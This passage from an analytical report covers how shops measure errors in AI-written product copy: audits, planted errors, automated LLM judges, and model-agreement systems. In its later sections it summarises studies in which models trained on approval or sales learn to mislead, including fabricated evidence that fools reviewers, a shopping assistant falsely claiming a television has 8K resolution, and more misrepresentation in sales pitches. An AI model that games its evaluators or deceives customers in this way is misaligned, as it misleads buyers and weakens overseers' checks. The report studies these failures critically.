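This assumption fails when the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the texts also contain 40 invented features, like the kettle's double wall, that nobody could detect from the product record. Both reviewers have only the record, so their lists don't change and the estimate stays at 60. The real total is 100, and together the reviewers missed 50 faults instead of ten. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, unless the second reviewer has different evidence, such as the product itself.

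The estimate can also come out too high. If one reviewer concentrates on numbers and the other on exaggeration, their lists may share only five faults, and the formula gives 240. False alarms also raise the estimate because two people rarely make the same one, so someone should confirm each fault before the shop does the calculation.

The cost is a second reading of every text in the sample. At five minutes each, 1,000 texts take about 83 hours per reviewer.

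If the shop uses several reviewers for normal screening as well, it has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound drafts, all independently. Requiring all three to accept a draft catches 94% of faults but wrongly rejects 14% of sound drafts. Requiring only two acceptances wrongly rejects under 1% of sound drafts but catches only 65% of faults, little better than one reviewer. Maisano and colleagues favour majority voting for factory samples because requiring unanimity rejects too many good batches. For allergen claims, unanimity looks better because the model can easily write another draft.

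### What comes back after publication

After a text is published, customers and others may reveal faults that no reviewer could have found by reading it. The table lists the main signals.

| Signal | What it can expose | How late it comes | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns marked "not as described" | Wrong size, colour or material | Days or weeks after delivery | Cheap goods that buyers keep or throw away |
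| Complaints | Faults that show up in use | When the buyer notices the problem | Buyers who don't bother to write |
| Seller appeals | Changes that hurt the seller | When the seller next reads the listing | False claims that help sales |
| Regulators' findings | Dangerous or widespread false claims | Often months or years | Most ordinary errors |

Returns and other customer reports require little extra reading until one arrives, but then somebody has to establish whether the text, the product or the courier was to blame. An honest buyer may still give the wrong reason for a return by picking the first option on the form.

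Under-reporting is worst for products that sell slowly. Suppose one in 50 buyers of a wrongly described kettle reports the description. After 200 sales, the shop has a 98% chance of having received at least one report. After 20 sales the chance is 33%, and after two sales it is 4%. Obscure products, which JD.com's system was partly built to cover, could keep a false description for years.

Complaints set a minimum for the number of faulty texts. A fall in complaints may only mean that fewer people bought the goods, so the shop should divide complaints by orders and compare texts that have been live for the same length of time. Complaints are more useful for deciding which texts to audit. For example, a cluster of returns for one brand of kettle is a good reason to read all of that brand's descriptions.

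Click rates are a poor substitute for checking the texts for errors. In Liu and colleagues' first online test, about 10% of the advertisements didn't match the products on the page they led to. Even so, the advertisements' overall click rate on phones was 1.21 percentage points higher than that of the old templates, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

### A one-page report

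A manager who sees the acceptance rate every morning should see the other measures beside it, each with the number of texts behind it. For the example shop, the page could look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the filter removed | 12% | 1,500 of 12,500 |
| Acceptance rate, counting only unedited approvals | 91% | 10,000 of 11,000 |
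| Catch rate from planted errors | 75% (69–81%) | 150 of 200 planted errors |
| Catch rate from audits | 71% (56–81%) | 400 accepted and 200 rejected texts |
| Sound drafts wrongly rejected | 3% | 60 of 200 rejected texts, scaled up |
| Published error rate, all faults | 2.8% (1.6–5.6%) | 24 faulty texts in 400, weighted |
| Severe: false allergen or safety claims | 0.05% (0.01–1.8%) | 1 of the 24 |
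| Major: wrong facts or invented features | 0.75% (0.3–2.8%) | 7 of the 24 |
| Minor: style and mild exaggeration | 2.0% (1.1–4.6%) | 16 of the 24 |
| Texts with a confirmed complaint after 60 days | 12 | Buyers' reports, so a minimum |

The page should also state which categories it covers, who did the audit, and any changes to the model, filter, review form or team since the last audit.

The two catch rates come from different evidence, so each can be used to check the other. The four-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the catch rate were 90% for planted errors and 60% in the audits, the planted errors would probably be too easy to spot, and the shop should rely on the audits.

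The row for severe faults is the least reassuring. The best estimate is five such texts among the week's 10,000, but the interval extends to about 180. Auditing another few hundred random texts would narrow the interval only slowly. The shop would do better to search for every accepted text that makes an allergen or safety claim and have someone check each one against the supplier's evidence. If 500 texts make such claims, checking them at five minutes each would take about 42 hours.

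## Automated judges and text tuned to pass

Audits, planted errors and second readings all take people's time, so a shop that publishes thousands of texts a day has good reason to give some of the checking to a model judge. The judge can screen drafts before people see them or replace human reviewers entirely. If verdicts or sales also influence what the writing model produces next, its text may get better at passing without getting more accurate.

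### Amazon's advertisement judge

Liu and colleagues built a judge for the search advertisements that their system generates. First, a program with fixed rules rejects texts that contain offensive language or mention sales or discounts, and checks that the texts for one search term differ enough from each other.

A language model then reads the remaining texts, along with the search term, details of matching products and some examples from marketing experts. It scores each text from 0 to 5 on relevance and generalization. Relevance is how well the text fits the search. Generalization is whether the text is broad enough, so a headline about one 1.7-litre kettle would score badly for "electric kettles". The judge accepts a text that scores at least 2 for relevance and 3 for generalization, the thresholds that best matched the reviewers' verdicts.

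Liu and colleagues also describe this step as a check on factual accuracy, because the model receives the product data. But accuracy has no score of its own, so a false claim affects the verdict only if it lowers one of the other two scores.

The team tested the judge on the 150,000 advertisements that people had already reviewed. It agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of them, at 1/200 of the cost and in 1/42 of the time.

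### What 89.57% agreement is worth

A judge that accepted every advertisement would have agreed with the reviewers on 97.21%, because that is the share they accepted. The paper gives the two kinds of disagreement separately, which is enough to work out the full counts:

| | Reviewers accepted | Reviewers rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 132,465 | 2,295 | 134,760 |
| Judge rejected | 13,350 | 1,890 | 15,240 |
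| Total | 145,815 | 4,185 | 150,000 |

The judge rejected about 45% of the advertisements that people had rejected. For each of these, it also rejected seven that people had accepted, so only about one in eight of its rejections agreed with people's decisions.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the matches that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

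If the judge and the reviewers kept their acceptance rates but gave unrelated verdicts, both would accept 87.33% of the advertisements (97.21% × 89.84%) and both would reject 0.28%, so they would agree on 87.62% by chance. The observed agreement of 89.57% is only two points higher, which gives a kappa of 0.16. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and a judge that accepted everything would score 0 despite agreeing with the reviewers on 97.21% of the advertisements.

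Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare, so 0.16 is weaker evidence against the judge here than it would be if reviewers had rejected half the advertisements. But a judge that rejected 90% of the advertisements reviewers rejected, and only 5% of those they accepted, would have scored about 0.47.

### When the judge may be right

The team's second check showed that the reviewers also made mistakes, so some of the judge's 13,350 extra rejections may have been correct. By the earlier calculation, the reviewers accepted about 4,374 faulty advertisements. Even if the judge rejected all of them, about two-thirds of its extra rejections would still be wrong.

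The judge's true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 85%, depending on which advertisements it rejected. If it had replaced the reviewers, between 0.8% and 4.9% of the published texts would have been faulty. The figure with the reviewers was 3%, so the judge could be much better than they were or barely better than no screening.

Rechecking 300 of the 13,350 extra rejections, chosen at random, would give an estimate of how many of those advertisements were faulty, and would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. If about a third were faulty, the judge had found nearly everything the reviewers missed. If only 3% were, it had done no better than picking accepted advertisements at random.

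### Stricter thresholds

Liu and colleagues also tried other settings. The last column of the table below shows the share of the judge's accepted texts that reviewers had rejected. Without a judge, that share would be 2.79%.

| What the judge used | Judge's acceptance rate | Reviewers' rejections caught | Texts rejected that reviewers had accepted | Reviewers' rejections among accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
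| Search term only | 63% | 45% | 53,130 | 2.4% |
| Search term and product data | 80% | 44% | 27,915 | 1.9% |
| Relevance 2, generalization 3 | 90% | 45% | 13,350 | 1.7% |
| Relevance 3, generalization 3 | 83% | 49% | 22,875 | 1.7% |
| Relevance 4, generalization 2 | 64% | 63% | 51,645 | 1.6% |
| Relevance 4, generalization 3 | 63% | 65% | 52,905 | 1.5% |

In the preferred setting, the judge let through 55% of the advertisements that people had rejected. The paper's table gives a false positive rate of 1.53% for this setting, which is easy to misread because it is a share of all advertisements, not just the rejected ones.

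The acceptance rate for the same texts ranged from 63% to 90% depending on the judge's settings, so a shop could raise its rate by 27 points without changing the copy.

The strictest setting catches 65% of the texts that reviewers reject, but it also discards so many good texts that the share of bad ones among those it accepts hardly falls. Amazon would need about 238,000 drafts instead of 167,000 to fill 150,000 places, assuming that replacements were no better or worse than the originals. A model could write the 71,000 extra drafts almost for free, but the strictest setting would keep out only about 240 more of the texts that reviewers reject. Showing the judge the product data helped more than raising its thresholds.

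### Updating the judge's instructions

Marketing rules and shoppers' interests change, so the team designed a procedure to keep the judge up to date. Reviewers and the judge both assess a sample of advertisements. A stronger model, the critic, then writes a report on where and why their verdicts differ, and proposes new instructions. The cycle repeats until agreement reaches a target or stops improving, and experts check only the final version.

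In one example, the critic proposed six scores, including one for accuracy. It defined accuracy as avoiding "overclaims or exaggerations", so copy that understated a kettle's capacity might still pass.

The gains were small. The original instructions matched people's verdicts on 68% of a test set, and the updated ones matched on 67% to 73%, depending on how the team chose the sample. Liu and colleagues write that all three sampling methods improved on the original instructions, but the method that aimed for variety did slightly worse than them. Every error rate in this comparison is a multiple of 1/174, which suggests that the test set had only 174 advertisements. If so, the best method matched people's verdicts on about seven more advertisements than the original instructions did, a difference that could easily be chance.

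Agreement was between 67% and 71% when experts set the thresholds, but fell to 52% when the critic also chose them. The team concludes that people still need to set the thresholds.

### Letting agreement between models settle the matter

Amazon's catalogue team published a different design in 2026. Arici's *How the Amazon.com Catalog Team built self-learning generative AI at scale* describes a system in which several small models work on the same product. One might extract an attribute such as the material, and another criticise the result. The system accepts the answer if the models agree. Otherwise, a larger model investigates and can look at customer reviews, reasons for returns and the seller's history.

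The larger model also writes a general lesson from each dispute, for example that certain technical terms alone don't establish what a product is for. The system stores these lessons by product category and adds the relevant ones to the small models' instructions. Sellers' appeals and customers' returns produce lessons too. Experts audit the stored lessons instead of sampling millions of outputs.

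Auditing lessons is an efficient use of experts' time, because correcting one bad lesson may prevent thousands of errors, rather than fixing a single product page. But a lesson can look sensible and still do damage, as Thumbtack's rule about category names containing "and" or "or" did. An audit also can't find errors that come from the small models' general knowledge rather than from a lesson.

The bigger weakness is that models can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two models each misread 10% of kettle capacities. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of kettles, and they will seldom give the same wrong number. But if they share a misreading that affects 6% of kettles, they will disagree about only 8%, and the shared errors will never reach the larger model. About one in 15 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Models with similar training data are likely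 to share some errors, such as assuming that a steel kettle has a double wall.

Arici recommends using falling disagreement as the main measure of the system's health. Disagreement falls when the models learn something true, but also when they learn the same mistake. Suppose one model describes 40 single-walled kettles as double-walled and the other doesn't. The larger model wrongly judges the first to be correct and stores the lesson that steel kettles have double walls. The following week, the models agree about those kettles, but all 40 descriptions are false.

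Arici recognizes part of this problem. He warns against "rubber-stamp evaluators" that approve everything, and notes that very low disagreement can reflect the models' limitations. He also reports that error rates fell continuously, but gives no figures. Auditing a random sample of the agreed answers would be the most useful addition, since nobody otherwise has a reason to look at them.

### Wayfair's cheaper checker

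Wayfair has published more about how well its checker works. The retailer describes its products with a set of about 47,000 possible tags, such as material and colour. A model compares each product's tags with the pictures and description, then keeps each tag, corrects it or marks it as unsure. Wayfair's *How We Used AI as a Lab Assistant to Run 110 Experiments* compares the old version with a cheaper one that the company chose in December 2025:

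| | Old version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79% | 80% |
| Recall | 67% | 60% |
| Suggestion accuracy | 37% | 46% |

Precision normally means the share of flagged tags that are wrong, and recall means the share of wrong tags that are flagged. By those definitions, the new version misses 40% of wrong tags, up from 33%. Suggestion accuracy is presumably how often the proposed replacement is right. If so, more than half of the suggestions were still wrong.

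Wayfair was probably sensible to choose the weaker checker. A trial on a million products would have cost about $400,000 with the old version, and the new, weaker one cut the projected cost by 94%. For the same money, Wayfair could check nearly 17 million products and find about 15 times as many wrong tags.

According to a later customer story from OpenAI (2026), whose models Wayfair uses, the system applies corrections it is confident in and notifies the supplier, but uncertain or high-risk ones need the supplier's confirmation first. Staff also audit samples, but the story doesn't include the results. In a screenshot, the system automatically changes a coffee table's listed wood from walnut to pine. This could keep a buyer from paying for the wrong wood, but if the correction is wrong, it adds a false statement to an accurate listing.

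Wayfair also uses a measure similar to the acceptance rate to decide when employees can be less involved. For requests from suppliers, it tracks the "alignment rate", the share of AI recommendations that match the employee's final decision. Types of work that consistently reach a set rate can become semi-autonomous. If employees see the recommendation before they decide, some of that alignment may come from deferring to it. Before making a type of work semi-autonomous, Wayfair could have some employees decide without seeing the recommendation and check whether the rate stays as high.

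### Trying again until a draft passes

Text can become more likely to pass an automated judge without any retraining. Amazon's advertising system replaces a headline that scores too low for relevance with a new one, so the published headline is one that scored high enough.

The effect depends on what the judge penalises. The advertisement judge penalises text that is too specific, which probably keeps out some false details. According to Amazon, a judge for its personalised product descriptions instead flags those that are "too generic" or leave out features that matter to the particular customer.

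Suppose a model invents an impressive feature in one kettle description out of five. The judge accepts 90% of the descriptions with an invented feature, because they are vivid and specific, but only 30% of the honest, plainer ones. If the system keeps trying until a description passes, every kettle will have an accepted description, but 43% of those descriptions will contain an invented feature, more than double the original share. A judge that penalises vague text therefore also needs to compare each specific claim with the product record.

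### Training on approval

Retraining can have a stronger effect. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of error, this training can make that error more common or more convincing.

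Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now obsolete. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and reviewers had three minutes with the passage to decide whether the answer was right. In another, the model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to test it. The team trained the model for the first task in two ways, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the team rewarded passing two simple tests, to imitate how people check code.

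Reviewers approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate. They also approved many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and training | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model fabricated evidence more persuasively, in one case with invented statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

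If the same thing happened in a shop, the acceptance rate would rise. Suppose 20% of drafts are faulty and reviewers accept 95% of the sound ones. If reviewers go from approving 41% of the faulty drafts to approving 65%, the acceptance rate rises from 84% to 89%, and the share of published drafts that are faulty rises from about 10% to 15%.

Other researchers have since challenged the experiment. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts. They found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages. Because of these two flaws, the writing model could learn only to make its answers sound right.

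The critics reran the general-preferences version with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the scores rose. They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

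The original team defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies cut long texts to save computing power. They had also deliberately withheld the passages from the scoring model, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critics are probably right that the original figures exaggerate the risk for well-run training, but the conditions they dispute are fairly common in product copy. If the supplier's record doesn't describe the kettle's walls, neither the writing model nor the reviewer has the facts, and approval can only reward a plausible guess. If the record is complete, the rerun gives some reason to expect training to make the text more accurate.

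Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) studied a shopping assistant, whose advice is closer to product copy. The assistant knew the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to rely on its advice. The team trained it on the ratings customers gave at the end of each conversation. The ratings rose steadily, while the customers' actual benefit fell until, on average, they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

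The remedy was to have the simulated customers rate the assistant only after they found out what they had bought. Both ratings and actual benefit then improved. A shop could similarly wait until the return period is over before treating a description as a good training example.

### Tuning for sales

A shop could train its model on what sells instead of on reviewers' opinions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote two sales pitches for an electronics product listed on Amazon, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

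They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the product:

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the original | Misrepresentation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
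| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

People also preferred the trained Llama model's text, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), more often than chance would plausibly explain.

The evidence on deception is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch per product, that would be a change from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. Misrepresentation rose most in Qwen, which gained almost no sales, so this part of the study doesn't establish that selling better required more false claims.

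Still, misrepresentation rose in all four cases, and the study found similar increases in most of its tests on election messages and social media posts. The effect is plausible, but its size in product copy is very uncertain.

In one example, the model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material before training. After training on winning pitches, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone. The product description didn't mention silicone, so the claim was unfaithful to the source, though it may well have been true.

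A small rise in false claims would matter at JD.com's scale but would hardly show in its acceptance rate. An increase of 0.32 percentage points would mean about 38 more misleading texts a day, out of the system's average of 11,900. Even if reviewers caught 40% of the additional texts, the acceptance rate would fall by only about 0.1 points.

### What JD.com's retraining might do

JD.com's published accounts don't specify whether its daily retraining used approved descriptions, clicks or sales, and they don't report accuracy over time. It's therefore unknown whether the retraining made the text more accurate, more persuasive or both. The evidence of a feedback loop is clearer for JD.com's newer writing tool for merchants, which the company tunes on clicks, purchases and feedback, but it hasn't published accuracy figures for that tool either.

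A simple example shows the likely effect if approved descriptions did go back into training. Suppose the model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are sound, 100 have obvious faults and 100 have faults that nobody could find from the product record. The reviewers reject the drafts with obvious faults and accept the rest, so the acceptance rate is 90%, and 100 of the 900 published texts (11.1%) are faulty.

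A new model that learns to imitate those 900 texts perfectly will stop making obvious errors. The reviewers will then accept every draft, raising the acceptance rate to 100%, but 11.1% of the published texts will still be faulty. The new model produces a smaller share of faulty drafts than the old one, but shoppers will see the same share of false descriptions as before. The reviewers' catch rate will fall from 50% to zero, although they haven't changed how they work.

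In practice, new product data might correct some hidden faults, while training that favours the most successful texts could make others more common. JD.com could check for these effects by auditing a fixed number of accepted texts every month and comparing the results with the changes in its training data.

### Experiments instead of reviewers

Amazon has also argued for replacing human review of product pages with live experiments. According to *Catalog AI*, a teaching notebook based on a Harvard Business Review article about the company's system, most of the generated titles and descriptions were unreliable at first, and only a small fraction improved sales. Amazon responded by filtering out poor text automatically, showing shoppers different versions, and using the results to guide later writing. The system can test millions of changes and discard most of them.

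There are good reasons to do this. Reviewers are poor at predicting what shoppers will find useful, they disagree with each other, and no company could employ enough of them to read millions of versions carefully. A randomised experiment also gives much better evidence about sales than a reviewer's opinion.

In the second online test of Amazon's generated advertisements, clicks rose by 8% on phones and 9% on desktop computers compared with the old templates, mainly because the search engine displayed the new advertisements more often. Liu and colleagues describe the 9% as a higher click-through rate in their summary, but their table shows no clear change in the share of viewers who clicked.

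Experiments also need many shoppers. If 5% of visitors buy a kettle, a test would need about 31,000 visitors per version for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 5.5%, and few individual products get that many. Amazon Science's *Evaluating the helpfulness of AI-enhanced catalogue data* describes statistical methods for extrapolating from sparse data. These methods help a company learn what kinds of information are generally useful, but they can't establish whether a particular kettle has a double wall.

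The main objection is that clicks and purchases don't measure whether the copy is true. JD.com's click tests had this limitation, as did a Wayfair test, which OpenAI reports in terms of impressions, clicks and page rank. A system that keeps the winning versions and writes more like them does much the same thing as El and Zou's training, but with real customers.

A better experiment would also count returns and complaints. Suppose 3% of buyers return a correctly described kettle as "not as described", and a false claim about its wall raises that to 4%. A test would need about 5,300 buyers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 106,000 visitors per version if 5% buy. A large retailer could run such a test for a style of writing across many products, but not for each description. The experiment would still miss false claims that buyers can't check, such as a smaller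 carbon footprint.

A shop also has to publish a text before an experiment can produce any evidence about it. That may be acceptable for two ways of praising a kettle's speed, but a false "dairy-free" claim could make customers ill, so someone has to verify it with the supplier first.
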